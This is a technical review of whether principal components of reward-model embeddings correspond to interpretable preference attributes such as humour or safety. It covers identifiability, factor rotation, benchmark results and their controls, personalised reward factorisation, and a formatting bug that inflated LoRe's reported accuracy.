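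For normally distributed data, the typical rotation between components j and k, in radians, is about √(vⱼvₖ/n)/|vⱼ − vₖ|, where n is the number of independent pairs. With the 550,000 pairs that Luo and colleagues used, this is about 0.8 degrees for two components whose variances differ by 10%, and about 8 degrees for a difference of 1%. With 5,000 pairs, a 10% difference gives 8 degrees, and the directions of components whose variances differ by 1% are effectively arbitrary. Sampling noise should therefore be a minor problem for the leading components of a DRM, unless some of their variances are almost equal. The choice of data is probably a bigger problem. The training collection combines several sources, and changing their proportions changes Σ. Adding more pairs from the same mixture would not reveal this effect.

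The theorem also applies to groups of components, where only the gaps between the group's variances and those outside it matter. If three variances are 1.01, 0.99 and 0.1, the first two axes are unstable, but the plane they span is stable. Similarly, the subspace of the first 50 components can be stable while the axes inside it rotate from sample to sample. As shown earlier, when margins are small, the adapted head depends only on that subspace. A DRM refitted to new data could then give nearly the same predictions even if none of its original named heads reappeared.

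An axis can also be stable without being a feature. In the politeness and caution example, the variances of 1.5 and 0.5 are far apart, so every large sample gives the same two wrong axes. A related problem arises in research on how networks learn. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split changes in a model's loss along perpendicular eigenvectors of its curvature, which they expect to be interpretable. But they warn that the top eigenvectors probably reflect the weights oscillating, and they discard directions along which the loss rises over the whole of training, so they could not choose which directions to keep from the eigenvalues alone.

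### Perpendicularity depends on the inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, but training a reward model does not favor it over the others, as the earlier stretching example showed. The Llama and Gemma families allow this kind of stretching directly, because the network multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant just before the head.

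Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity which changes under such a rescaling is a property of one particular set of stored weights, not of the function the model computes. In their classification, the span of a set of directions survives any invertible linear change of coordinates, whereas cosines, perpendicularity and the leading principal subspace survive only rotations and uniform rescaling. Taking the difference between two average embeddings requires no inner product, but principal component analysis needs one to compare variances. Yao and colleagues accept that developers deploy a single set of weights and that its geometry is a fact about it, but they say that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs.

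If training does not supply an inner product, one could choose it on other grounds, as Park and colleagues do for language models. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English versus French is separable from male versus female, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but it is not separable from English versus Russian. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

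To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uninformative about its value on a separable concept. Write γ for the vector that a language model uses to score a possible next word. Their inner product is then

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of γ over the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which means rescaling the space until they vary equally in every direction, and then using the ordinary dot product. The assumption does not determine the answer completely. It leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without claiming a principle for doing so. In LLaMA-2, most pairs among their 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular, with larger overlaps between related concepts, such as pairs of languages.

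*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what such results show. It applied the whitening method from a follow-up paper to emotion words and found joy roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to be opposites. It found the same pattern for invented categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for word vectors from an untrained network. Whitening pushes word vectors apart, and most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular already. The causal inner product may still be a sensible convention, but finding that concepts are perpendicular under it is weak evidence about the model.

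A reward model has one output and no vocabulary to whiten, so the closest equivalent is to whiten the difference vectors with their own covariance. In the 60-degree example, this divides the first component's coordinate by √1.5 and the second's by √0.5, which makes politeness and caution exactly perpendicular. But it also gives every direction a variance of 1, so principal component analysis can no longer use differences in variance to choose axes.

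Some linear properties do not depend on these choices. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem that, under specific conditions, such a property holds in either all or none of the models that give the same probabilities. The theorem takes its name from *All or None* (2024), which concerns models that predict the next token. A reward model's single output constrains its embedding much less than thousands of token probabilities do, so the theorem may not carry over to reward models.

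### Rotating the factors without changing a prediction

Psychologists faced the same problem long before neural networks. Factor analysis explains many measurements, such as the answers to an exam, by a few hidden factors, such as verbal and mathematical ability. The factors are not unique, because one can mix them and adjust each student's factor scores to compensate.

The same freedom exists for reward heads. Put K reward directions side by side as the columns of a table V, and let the vector k hold a user's weights on them, so that the user's reward head is Vk. For any invertible K × K matrix R,

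(VR)(R⁻¹k) = Vk

For an invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and each user's weights k with R⁻¹k changes no predictions, but it can completely change the interpretation of the users' preferences. Suppose the weights on two directions, v₁ and v₂, are (3, 1) for Ana and (1, 3) for Ben. Both users like both attributes, but Ana cares mostly about the first and Ben mostly about the second. The same scores can be written using v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, with weights of (2, 1) for Ana and (2, −1) for Ben. In this description, they agree exactly about the first attribute and want opposite things from the second.

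Given enough varied data, the comparisons can identify each user's reward function, up to a shift for each prompt. If the users' heads differ in enough ways to need all K directions, the comparisons also identify the subspace that the columns of V span. They can identify anything calculated from the heads themselves, such as the difference between Ana's head and Ben's. They cannot identify the individual columns, the weights on them or the number of attributes a user appears to care about. They also cannot identify the cosine between a column and a concept vector, which is why *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* avoids interpreting raw columns.

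Principal component analysis chooses one basis by requiring perpendicular axes ordered by variance. When the variances differ, only one set of axes satisfies this rule, apart from their signs. This uniqueness does not show that the axes are the attributes behind the preferences, because the rule is a convention that the analyst imposes on the data.

### When an analyst can recover the axes

Some assumptions make the original attributes recoverable. The simplest are that the attribute directions are perpendicular, the amounts sᵢ are uncorrelated, and their variances are all different. Principal component analysis then recovers the attributes, because their directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. All three conditions matter. If two perpendicular attributes have equal variance and any correlation, even 0.01, the components lie along their sum and difference, as in the example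 with overlap.

Other methods can find directions that are not perpendicular by using more than variances. Independent component analysis assumes that the attributes are statistically independent and non-Gaussian. If two independent attributes are Gaussian with equal variance, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Maxwell proved in 1860 that, for independent variables, only Gaussian distributions have this property. If each attribute is usually absent and occasionally large, the plot looks like a plus sign, and its arms show where the axes are.

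Varimax, a method that dates from 1958, looks for those arms. It rotates the axes to make the average fourth powers of the scores along them as large as possible in total. For scores with mean 0 and variance 1, the average fourth power is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. An attribute that is 0 in 90% of pairs and otherwise equally likely to be +√10 or −√10 has variance 1 and kurtosis 10. The table gives the total that varimax maximises when two attributes have been whitened and the axes are then rotated:

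| Angle between the axes and the attributes | Independent, each absent from 90% of pairs | Independent and Gaussian | Both Gaussian in the same 30% of pairs, absent from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| 22.5° | 16.5 | 6 | 20 |
| 45° | 13 | 6 | 20 |

In the first case, the total is largest when the axes coincide with the attributes. In the Gaussian case, every rotation gives the same total, so the total cannot identify the attributes. The last column shows why heavy tails alone are not enough to identify them. Each attribute again has a kurtosis of 10, but the two are not independent because they vary in the same pairs, and every rotation gives the same total.

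This is enough to solve the 60-degree example if politeness and caution are independent and rare. Principal component analysis first gives the scores 0.87(s₁ + s₂) and 0.5(s₁ − s₂). Dividing each by its standard deviation gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Varimax rotates these by 45 degrees, which gives s₁ and s₂, up to order and sign. Averaging s₁z over all pairs then gives a₁, and averaging s₂z gives a₂, with the correct 60-degree angle between them. Without the division by standard deviations, rotating u₁ and u₂ can only produce another perpendicular pair.

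Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, prove that a varimax rotation of the principal components recovers the hidden factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. They show that this still holds for noisy data tables as the tables grow large. The result answers an objection that statisticians had raised since at least the 1940s, that factors one can rotate freely cannot mean anything. The objection is correct for Gaussian factors, but Rohe and Zeng argue that people wrongly extended it to all factors.

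In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Thurstone recommended choosing the rotation that makes most scores zero. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3, so data that fit Thurstone's advice are also data on which varimax works. If the variable averages zero, as centred differences do, it only needs to be zero more than two-thirds of the time. Thurstone also told analysts to plot the scores for each pair of factors and look for streaks radiating from the centre. In a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain, Rohe and Zeng found such streaks at an angle to the principal components, and varimax lined them up with the axes. They first had to discard 12 of the 50 leading components, which were dominated by a few unusual articles, and then kept only 8 of the rest.

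*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives conditions under which varimax succeeds or fails as the number of factors grows or their kurtosis falls towards 3. The number of factors matters for anyone hoping to rotate 50 or 100 components. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) proposes finding the rotated axes one at a time, but it still assumes independent factors with a kurtosis above 3.

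Sparsity can also help when there are more attributes than dimensions, which the methods above do not allow. In the three-spoke plane, suppose that each pair of answers differs in only one attribute. The covariance is still 1.5I up to scale, but the points now lie on three lines, so the directions are visible in a plot. A method that looks for a short list of active directions behind each point can find all three. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on the size of each coefficient leaves only the freedom to reorder the directions and flip their signs. This removes a symmetry from the fitting rule, but it does not guarantee that the fitted directions are the model's own. Sparse autoencoders, which use this idea, also have other problems.

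### Whether preference attributes meet the conditions

The conditions for principal component analysis look unlikely to hold beyond the first few components. Leading variances may well be distinct, but attributes of text are usually correlated. For example, longer answers tend to be more detailed, and if a pair compares a strong model's answer with a weak one's, the better answer is likely to be more accurate, clearer and better organised. There is also no reason for the directions to be perpendicular, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* found heavy overlap among named qualities in one widely used reward model.

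Independent component analysis does not require perpendicular directions, but it assumes that the components are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The strong-against-weak pairs violate this assumption, and so do near-duplicates. If some pairs contain two almost identical answers and others contain two very different ones, all attributes vary little in the first group and a lot in the second. Every component then has heavy tails whether or not it is an attribute, as in the last column of the table. High kurtosis is therefore not enough to identify an attribute. An analyst should also check that the kurtosis changes as the axes rotate, or look for Thurstone's streaks.

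Sparsity seems plausible for some attributes but not others. Most pairs of answers do not differ in whether they contain a joke, a refusal or a block of code, but nearly all differ somewhat in length, fluency and helpfulness, which are closer to the qualities people usually want to name. Comparing answers also makes the problem harder, because difference vectors are closer to Gaussian than the embeddings they come from. If an attribute varies independently in the two answers, the difference has half the excess kurtosis that the attribute has in single answers.

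Better data could make the principal components more likely to match individual features. Drawing both answers from the same model would remove the gap in general quality between strong and weak models. Editing one attribute at a time would make the differences sparse, but someone would have to choose the attributes in advance, which DRM was meant to avoid. Even a perfectly recovered axis could have no effect on the reward, like length in the earlier example.

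## Benchmark tests of single directions against named attributes

Principal components probably do not recover attributes in general, but an individual component could still match a particular attribute. One can test this directly by counting how often a component head gives the higher score to the answer with more of the attribute. Luo and colleagues did this for the components with the most variance, and some of their heads did far better than a trained reward head. This shows that the embeddings hold considerable information about attributes such as humour. It is weaker evidence for this choice of axes, because no experiment compared the components with other axes for the same subspace.

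### The test pairs

Luo and colleagues used two public test sets. One of them, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of answers from 22 smaller collections. The team reports RewardBench results for four broad categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other, called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data. Each item has a prompt, two answers and two criteria that favour opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer gives facts about nutrition and history and the other discusses the pizza industry, so which is better depends on the criterion. When people judged 100 items with short criteria, they agreed with the labels 97% of the time.

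Luo and colleagues used five categories from the RPR test set: user-friendliness, narrative, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. They left out other categories for lack of data. Their reported accuracies are consistent with 89, 80, 104, 84 and 84 pairs respectively, or 441 in total.

These pairs do not isolate an attribute. Each humour pair compares an answer written to be funny with one written to meet some other criterion, so a head could do well on these pairs by penalising formality.

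Luo and colleagues also do not say whether they put the criterion in the prompt. Without it, a reward model must average about 0.5 on the full test set, because the criteria favour each answer equally often. Pitis and colleagues measured 0.51 and 0.52 for two general-purpose reward models without the criterion, and 0.87 and 0.88 with it. A trained head on Llama3-8B-RM scores 0.853 on the five categories, so the prompts probably included the criterion, though results on five selected categories may differ from results on the full set. If they did, a head that picks the funny answer might be detecting that the answer does what the prompt asked. This is easy to check with RPR by swapping the criterion and seeing whether the head still prefers the funnier answer.

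### Scores of the best heads

For each attribute, Luo and colleagues report the highest accuracy among the top 100 heads. They compare it with the accuracy of a single head that they trained on all 550,000 comparisons, using the same fixed network.

| Test pairs | Gemma-2B-RM, best component | Gemma-2B-RM, trained head | Llama3-8B-RM, best component | Llama3-8B-RM, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
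| RewardBench, overall | 0.735 (head_0) | 0.733 | 0.869 (head_0) | 0.862 |
| Chat | 0.950 (head_0) | 0.944 | 0.986 (head_0) | 0.983 |
| Hard chat | 0.660 (head_3) | 0.467 | 0.695 (head_3) | 0.684 |
| Safety | 0.745 (head_0, head_8) | 0.759 | 0.886 (head_0) | 0.868 |
| Reasoning | 0.821 (head_32) | 0.759 | 0.923 (head_0) | 0.912 |
| RPR, overall | 0.735 (head_0) | 0.714 | 0.839 (head_0) | 0.853 |
| User-friendliness | 0.798 (head_9, head_26) | 0.506 | 0.899 (head_10) | 0.719 |
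| Narrative | 0.825 (head_12) | 0.662 | 0.912 (head_5) | 0.838 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.885 (head_12) | 0.817 | 0.981 (head_37) | 0.875 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 (head_34) | 0.881 | 0.964 (head_0) | 0.940 |
| Humour | 0.964 (head_9) | 0.690 | 0.952 (head_7, head_37) | 0.893 |

On humour, Gemma-2B-RM's trained head ranks 58 of the 84 pairs correctly, while head_9 ranks 81. On user-friendliness, the trained head performs at chance, while head_9 ranks about four in five pairs correctly. Llama3-8B-RM's trained head ranks 75 of the humour pairs correctly, and the best components add only five more. Components are numbered in order of variance within each model, so head_9 in one model has no particular relation to head_9 in the other.

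The comparison is uneven because the trained head learned to predict overall preference, whereas Luo and colleagues picked head_9 because it did best on humour. The trained head's low score on humour still shows that training on 550,000 comparisons either gave head_9 little weight or let other directions outweigh it. So the accuracy of head_9 shows what one can read from the embedding, and the gap between the two heads suggests that the overall reward depends fairly little on head_9.

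Overall, head_0 does about as well as the trained head. Its leads of 0.002 and 0.007 on RewardBench probably mean little, because Luo and colleagues give two RewardBench scores for the trained Llama3-8B-RM head, 0.862 and 0.871, which differ by more than either lead. Matching a trained head is still impressive for a direction found with almost no use of the labels, and it fits the stretching hypothesis described earlier.

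Luo and colleagues give safety as an example of an attribute that a component may capture, but there is no sign of a safety component in their scores. In Gemma-2B-RM, no component matches the trained head on safety, and the two that come closest include head_0, the best head overall. In Llama3-8B-RM, head_0 leads on safety, but also on chat, reasoning and rigour. The weights that Luo and colleagues fitted to safety pairs in Gemma-2B-RM were also spread fairly evenly over the heads.

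### Humour or user-friendliness

If a head scores highest on two attributes, neither attribute is a good name for it. In Gemma-2B-RM, head_9 scores highest on humour and ties for highest on user-friendliness, while head_12 scores highest on both narrative and creativity. The specificity ratio introduced earlier can be applied here by using accuracy above chance as the effect. With user-friendliness as the only control, head_9's ratio for humour is 0.464/(0.464 + 0.298) = 0.61. Adding other attributes as controls would lower the ratio if the head also beat chance on them.

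The published table gives only the winners' scores, but we can use them to calculate an upper limit on head_9's accuracy elsewhere. head_0 has the highest overall score on RPR, with 324 of the 441 pairs right, so head_9 can't get more than 324 right in total. It gets 81 right on humour and 71 on user-friendliness, which leaves at most 172 of the other 268, or 64%. By the same calculation, head_12 can get at most 65% right outside narrative and creativity.

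So the heads are selective for pairs of attributes rather than single ones. Head_9 is also unlikely to be a general detector of answers that meet the stated criterion, since such a detector should do well on all five categories. A conversational tone would explain its scores about as well as humour would. Collecting funny answers in a formal style and friendly answers without jokes could separate the two explanations.

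The grouping is different in Llama3-8B-RM, where head_37 leads on creativity and ties on humour, and a different head leads on user-friendliness. If principal component analysis reliably isolated humour, one would expect it to appear separately from other attributes in both models.

Luo and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on a different sample of comparisons. Refitting on only the human-labelled data, and separately on only the GPT-labelled data, would show whether any axis close to head_9 reappears. They also did not edit texts or alter the network's earlier layers, so their experiments do not show whether changing how funny a text is changes the score of head_9 while other attributes stay fixed.

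### Choosing the best of 100

Luo and colleagues chose the best head for each attribute using the same pairs on which they report its accuracy, which biases the scores upwards. Luck alone cannot explain the humour score of 0.964, because the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 0.64.

Selecting the best head could still inflate the less extreme scores. If 100 heads all had a true accuracy of 0.75 and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 0.87 on 80 pairs. The real bias is probably smaller, because only a few heads are likely to be good at any one attribute. Choosing the head on half of the pairs and scoring it on the other half would remove the bias.

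But random guessing is too easy a standard, because real directions in an embedding do not behave like independent random guesses. If funny answers differ from other answers in a consistent way, every direction even slightly aligned with this average difference will do better than chance on humour. For example, suppose the difference vectors vary equally in 100 dimensions, and the average difference between the funnier answer and the other is five times the standard deviation along any one direction. If we choose each direction's sign to give the higher accuracy, a typical random direction ranks about 63% of pairs correctly, and the best of 100 ranks about 91% correctly, even though its cosine with the average difference is only about 0.27.

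These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for the two reward models. The fair comparison for head_9 is the best of 100 random directions in the same embedding, with their signs chosen the same way. head_9 would be remarkable if that best random direction scored 0.70, but not very special if it scored 0.93.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar control for a direction that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary user prompts. It scored ten random directions at each layer of six models, and their average was close to 0.5, which is chance level. The average would be close to 0.5 in any case, because a random direction u and its opposite −u are equally likely to be drawn and their scores add up to 1. The narrow spread around the average is more informative, because it means that individual random directions also separated the prompts poorly.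 However, a sample of ten shows little about how well the best of 100 random directions would score.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite embeddings using a learned dictionary of directions, with control versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The controls scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained versions. Without the controls, the 0.90 would look like stronger evidence than it is.

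### Adapting to an attribute with random heads

Luo and colleagues did use random heads in their other main experiment, where they combined 100 heads into one by the weighting rule described earlier, using a few labelled pairs for each attribute. For the controls, they replaced the components with heads whose weights they drew at random from a uniform or Gaussian distribution and rescaled to length one. The table gives overall accuracy for the two reward models, averaged over 20 draws of the labelled pairs.

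| Embeddings and test set | Trained single head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM, RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B-RM, RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | not given | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2B-RM, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Llama3-8B-RM, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
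| Gemma-2-9b-it, RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | not given | 0.830 |

DRM has the best overall score in every row. On RPR with Gemma-2B-RM, DRM improves on the trained head by 0.186, and uniform random heads improve on the trained head by 0.134, or 72% as much. Most of DRM's gain therefore comes from having labelled examples of the attribute, which the trained head does not use, and does not need principal components. On RewardBench with the same model, the random heads achieve about two-thirds of DRM's gain.

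Random heads can do this because the weighting rule moves the combined head towards the average labelled difference vector. A hundred random directions in 2,048 dimensions capture about 5% of that vector's squared length. This share can be enough to rank most pairs correctly if the preferred answers differ consistently from the others.

The results differ for Gemma-2-9b-it, the ordinary chat model. On RPR, random heads score 0.630, the trained head 0.746 and DRM 0.796, so the leading components here clearly contain something that random directions mostly lack. Luo and colleagues write that DRM beats the trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR with this model, but those percentages match the gains over the random heads. Their table gives gains over the trained head of 9.4% and 6.7%.

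The random-head scores are hard to interpret. In thousands of dimensions, normalised vectors from a Gaussian and from a uniform distribution centred on zero behave almost identically. But on RPR, the uniform heads score 0.077 higher than the Gaussian heads with Gemma-2B-RM and 0.052 lower with Llama3-8B-RM. DRM's advantage over the better control is also about 0.05 in both models. Either the uniform distribution was not centred on zero, or one set of 100 random heads can score very differently from another. The published standard deviations measure variation across new draws of the labelled pairs, and Luo and colleagues do not mention redrawing the heads.

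Such large differences could plausibly arise if the random heads had no negatives. In DRM, every head has a negative, so the two cancel when the labelled pairs favour neither. Luo and colleagues mention negatives only for DRM. Without them, the combined random head would include the average of 100 random vectors regardless of the labels, and that average could help or hurt by chance. Adding the negatives and repeating the experiment with many sets of random heads would make the control fairer.

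With Llama3-8B-RM, DRM's entire gain on RewardBench comes from hard chat, where accuracy rises from 0.684 to 0.755. DRM is slightly worse than the trained head on the other three categories. On safety, uniform random heads beat DRM with both reward models, by 0.017 and 0.018.

### Rotating the axes inside the subspace

Even a perfect version of this control could not show that individual DRM axes are meaningful. Random heads span a random subspace, while DRM heads span the subspace in which the difference vectors vary most. If DRM heads perform better, the natural explanation is that their subspace contains more of what distinguishes the answers, which could be true even if none of the axes meant anything.

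Testing the axes requires changing them while keeping the subspace they span. A random rotation of the 50 components within that subspace gives 50 new perpendicular directions that can express exactly the same reward heads. One would repeat this with many random rotations, recording for each the accuracy after adaptation and the best accuracy of a single head on each attribute.

The accuracy after adaptation will probably change little, because for small margins the adapted head depends only on the subspace. The single-head scores are more informative. If almost no rotation produces an axis that reaches 0.964 on humour, the principal components include an unusually good axis for humour, but if many rotations do, the components are one arbitrary choice among many.

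This control can mislead when one component has much more variance than the others. Suppose head_0 has 25 times the variance of each of the other 49 components. After a random rotation, it will supply on average about a third of the variance along each new axis, so all the new heads will partly reproduce head_0's scores. They might then look unselective only because head_0 dominates. Rescaling the components to equal variance before rotating them avoids this problem, as does rotating only among components with similar variances.

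Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran the same kind of test on an image network. They counted how many visual concepts, such as lamps or bicycle wheels, matched the active region of at least one unit in a 256-unit layer. Randomly rotating the layer's axes reduced the number of matched concepts by 80%, even though the rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. The experiment could have found no difference between the original and rotated axes, so its result shows that the original axes were special in that network.

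However, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that in some networks, rotation did not reduce the interpretability of units in layers without an activation function, a step that treats each coordinate separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. A reward head takes a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates with no such step in between, so there is little reason to expect those coordinates to be more interpretable than other directions. The result does not settle how interpretable principal components would be, because they are not the network's own coordinates.

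*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) compared several sets of axes for the same 300-dimensional word embeddings by testing whether the top words along each axis shared a meaning. Axes from independent component analysis did better than principal components, varimax axes and another whitened set. All these sets contain the same information, because they differ only by a rotation once the embeddings are whitened. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) recommends searching for more interpretable rotations within a principal subspace, because components with similar variances may be mixtures of simpler ones.

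Predictive accuracy may not even identify a unique subspace. In two experiments with about 450 people each, *From Weights to Words* compared how well three sets of ten directions predicted choices between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. The sets were directions that a language model had named in advance, the first ten principal components, and random directions. The named directions and the components both clearly beat the random ones. The named directions did better than the components on dilemmas and about equally well on films, although they captured only 58% and 47% as much variance as the components.

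For chatbot answers, where the named attributes included conciseness, structure and clarity, 15 named directions captured 14% as much variance as the first 15 components. The embeddings came from a general text encoder, so a reward model's embeddings might give a higher figure. But in that encoder, most of the variance along the leading components lies outside the qualities that the language model listed as relevant to people's choices.

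### Correlations between the weights for different attributes

Luo and colleagues also compare attributes by correlating each pair's fitted weights across the 100 heads. In Gemma-2B-RM, narrative correlates at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity, while scientific rigour correlates at −0.46 with chat and −0.35 with narrative. Luo and colleagues suggest that some attributes may be redundant and that rigour may conflict with other preferences.

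The correlations do not depend on the components having meanings. For small margins, the weights on a component and its negative are about (1 + m/2)/100 and (1 − m/2)/100, where m is the average projection of the labelled difference vectors onto the component. Over all 100 heads, the correlation between two attributes is therefore approximately

(m₁n₁ + … + m₅₀n₅₀) / √((m₁² + … + m₅₀²)(n₁² + … + n₅₀²))

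where the n's are the average projections for the other attribute. This is the cosine of the angle between the two average difference vectors within the subspace, and rotating the axes does not change it. With larger margins the axes matter more, but there is also a new source of correlation. A component with large margins and no predictive value gets a low weight with either sign, for every attribute that it fails to predict, which makes the lists look more alike.

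The correlation of 0.87 is too large to be noise, and GPT-4 Turbo's funny, creative and story-like answers plausibly have a similar style. The correlation also counts against naming each head after the attributes on which it beats the other heads. The weights for humour and narrative are almost the same, so the two adapted heads must rely largely on the same components, even though the best single head is head_9 for humour and head_12 for narrative.

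The negative correlations are harder to trust. With fifty components, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, or more if a few components dominate. The nine attributes form 36 pairs, so the largest correlation would be around 0.34 in size by chance alone. A correlation of −0.35 is therefore unremarkable, while −0.46 is suggestive. Even a solid negative correlation would not show that people who value rigour dislike chat, because the rigour and chat examples come from different test sets, with different prompts and writers, and nobody in either set had to choose between the two qualities.

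### Wellbeing in the first component

The idea that a leading component may encode something people value predates DRM. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, used pairs of short scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, a person eats either a sour apple or a laundry detergent pod. They applied principal component analysis to the embeddings and used these rankings to choose the sign of the first component and a threshold.

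With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the first component ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model trained on the full set of labelled scenarios, reached 74.6%. The test set has about 5,000 pairs, so sampling error is small. However, Freire and colleagues tried 14 models and five ways of phrasing the input, and they highlight this result as particularly good. In the DeBERTa family, the first component sometimes became less accurate as the models grew larger.

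The result depends on a dataset built around one attribute. If scenarios differ mainly in how pleasant they are, pleasantness should be a major source of variance, and Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such data is a form of supervision. DRM's training data mix many kinds of prompt and answer, so there is no similar reason to expect its first component to represent any one attribute. A single component also didn't hold all of the information about wellbeing, since accuracy rose to 81.84% in their best setting with 300 components.

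No one seems to have published a replication of the DRM attribute scores with rotated axes or with the best of many random directions. The survey by Sun and van der Schaar describes DRM as highly interpretable and repeats the claim that different heads specialise in different attributes, but adds no new test. Sun also co-wrote the DRM paper.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not inspect each head to see what it represents, because there were thousands. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a way to automate this inspection. For each principal component of a set of answers, GPT-4 receives the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers and has to name the property that best separates them.

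The weakness of this approach is that GPT-4 can suggest a name for any two groups of texts, including the extremes of a random direction. A name is more convincing if a second judge, who sees only the name, can use it to predict how the head ranks new answers. Repeating the procedure on rotated axes would show whether names for principal components predict these rankings better than names for arbitrary directions in the same subspace.

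## Tests with many annotators and with planted preferences

Luo and colleagues built their axes without using information about who made each choice, and leaving this out can hide disagreement between people. In the earlier example of length and quality, the fitted weight on length was zero because the preferred answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. This could happen if nobody cared about length, or if half the people always wanted longer answers and the other half always wanted shorter ones. Recording who made each choice distinguishes the two cases, and in the second, length becomes the main axis along which people disagree.

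Several methods look for reward directions in this kind of disagreement. The most careful test found no measurable benefit from fitting individual people, although the same method easily found preferences the researchers had planted. The test also found pairs of almost perpendicular directions that still score answers similarly.

### Axes from disagreement

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling, 2025) gives person i a reward head of the form described earlier, Vkᵢ, where everyone shares the K directions in V and each person has their own weights kᵢ. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. LoRe takes embeddings from a fixed reward model and fits V and the weights jointly with the Bradley–Terry loss. A new person then needs only K numbers, perhaps 8, instead of the 4,096 needed for a separate reward head.

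If everyone wanted the same things, one direction would be enough. Further directions help only with choices on which people differ. Suppose that Ana's reward head is (1, 2) on length and quality, and Ben's is (−1, 2). Their average is (0, 2), and they deviate from it by (1, 0) and (−1, 0). All of their disagreement is about length, however much or little length varies in the data. (The individual columns of V remain arbitrary, because of the rotational freedom described earlier.)

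A related method, PReF, comes from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues. It factorises a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers to get a first guess at the shared scores and personal weights. Further training refines both. The method requires many people to judge the same pairs, which rarely happens in real datasets. The participants in PRISM, a large collection of human ratings, all wrote their own prompts. To use the dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had AI judges play the participants and supply 50 judgements per prompt.

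PReF recovered some planted traits. In one dataset, each of 84 simulated people had two traits, such as a taste for concise answers, and GPT-4's names for some of the recovered axes closely matched the traits. The evidence from real people is weaker. PReF estimated weights for 28 volunteers from 15 choices each. The volunteers then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's default answers and preferred the personalised ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). But they never saw answers personalised for a different volunteer, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would have liked.

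Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give each person a probability distribution over weights instead of fixed weights, so that someone with few recorded choices gets a less certain estimate. Their method predicted 61.8% of choices on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a single shared model and 60.0% for LoRe. Personal weights may not explain the gain, because the method's accuracy fell to 58.2% with the ordinary loss in place of the uncertainty-weighted one.

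### A direction that detected brackets

LoRe's developers originally reported 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single shared model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found a likely reason for the discrepancy while preparing LoRe as a baseline for *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*.

LoRe's public code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list, which prints with square brackets and quotation marks around its contents. The reward model received this formatting as part of the text, so a direction that detected the brackets could distinguish the preferred answer almost every time. This also worked on the held-out pairs because the same code had prepared them. Accuracy was about 0.98, and every column of V converged on this one direction.

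Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides the same way and discarded the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected answer. Accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the original reward head, and the columns stopped converging. They also fixed LoRe's optional penalty on directions that differ from the original reward head. The code had loaded the reward model without its scoring layer and used a column from an unrelated internal layer instead.

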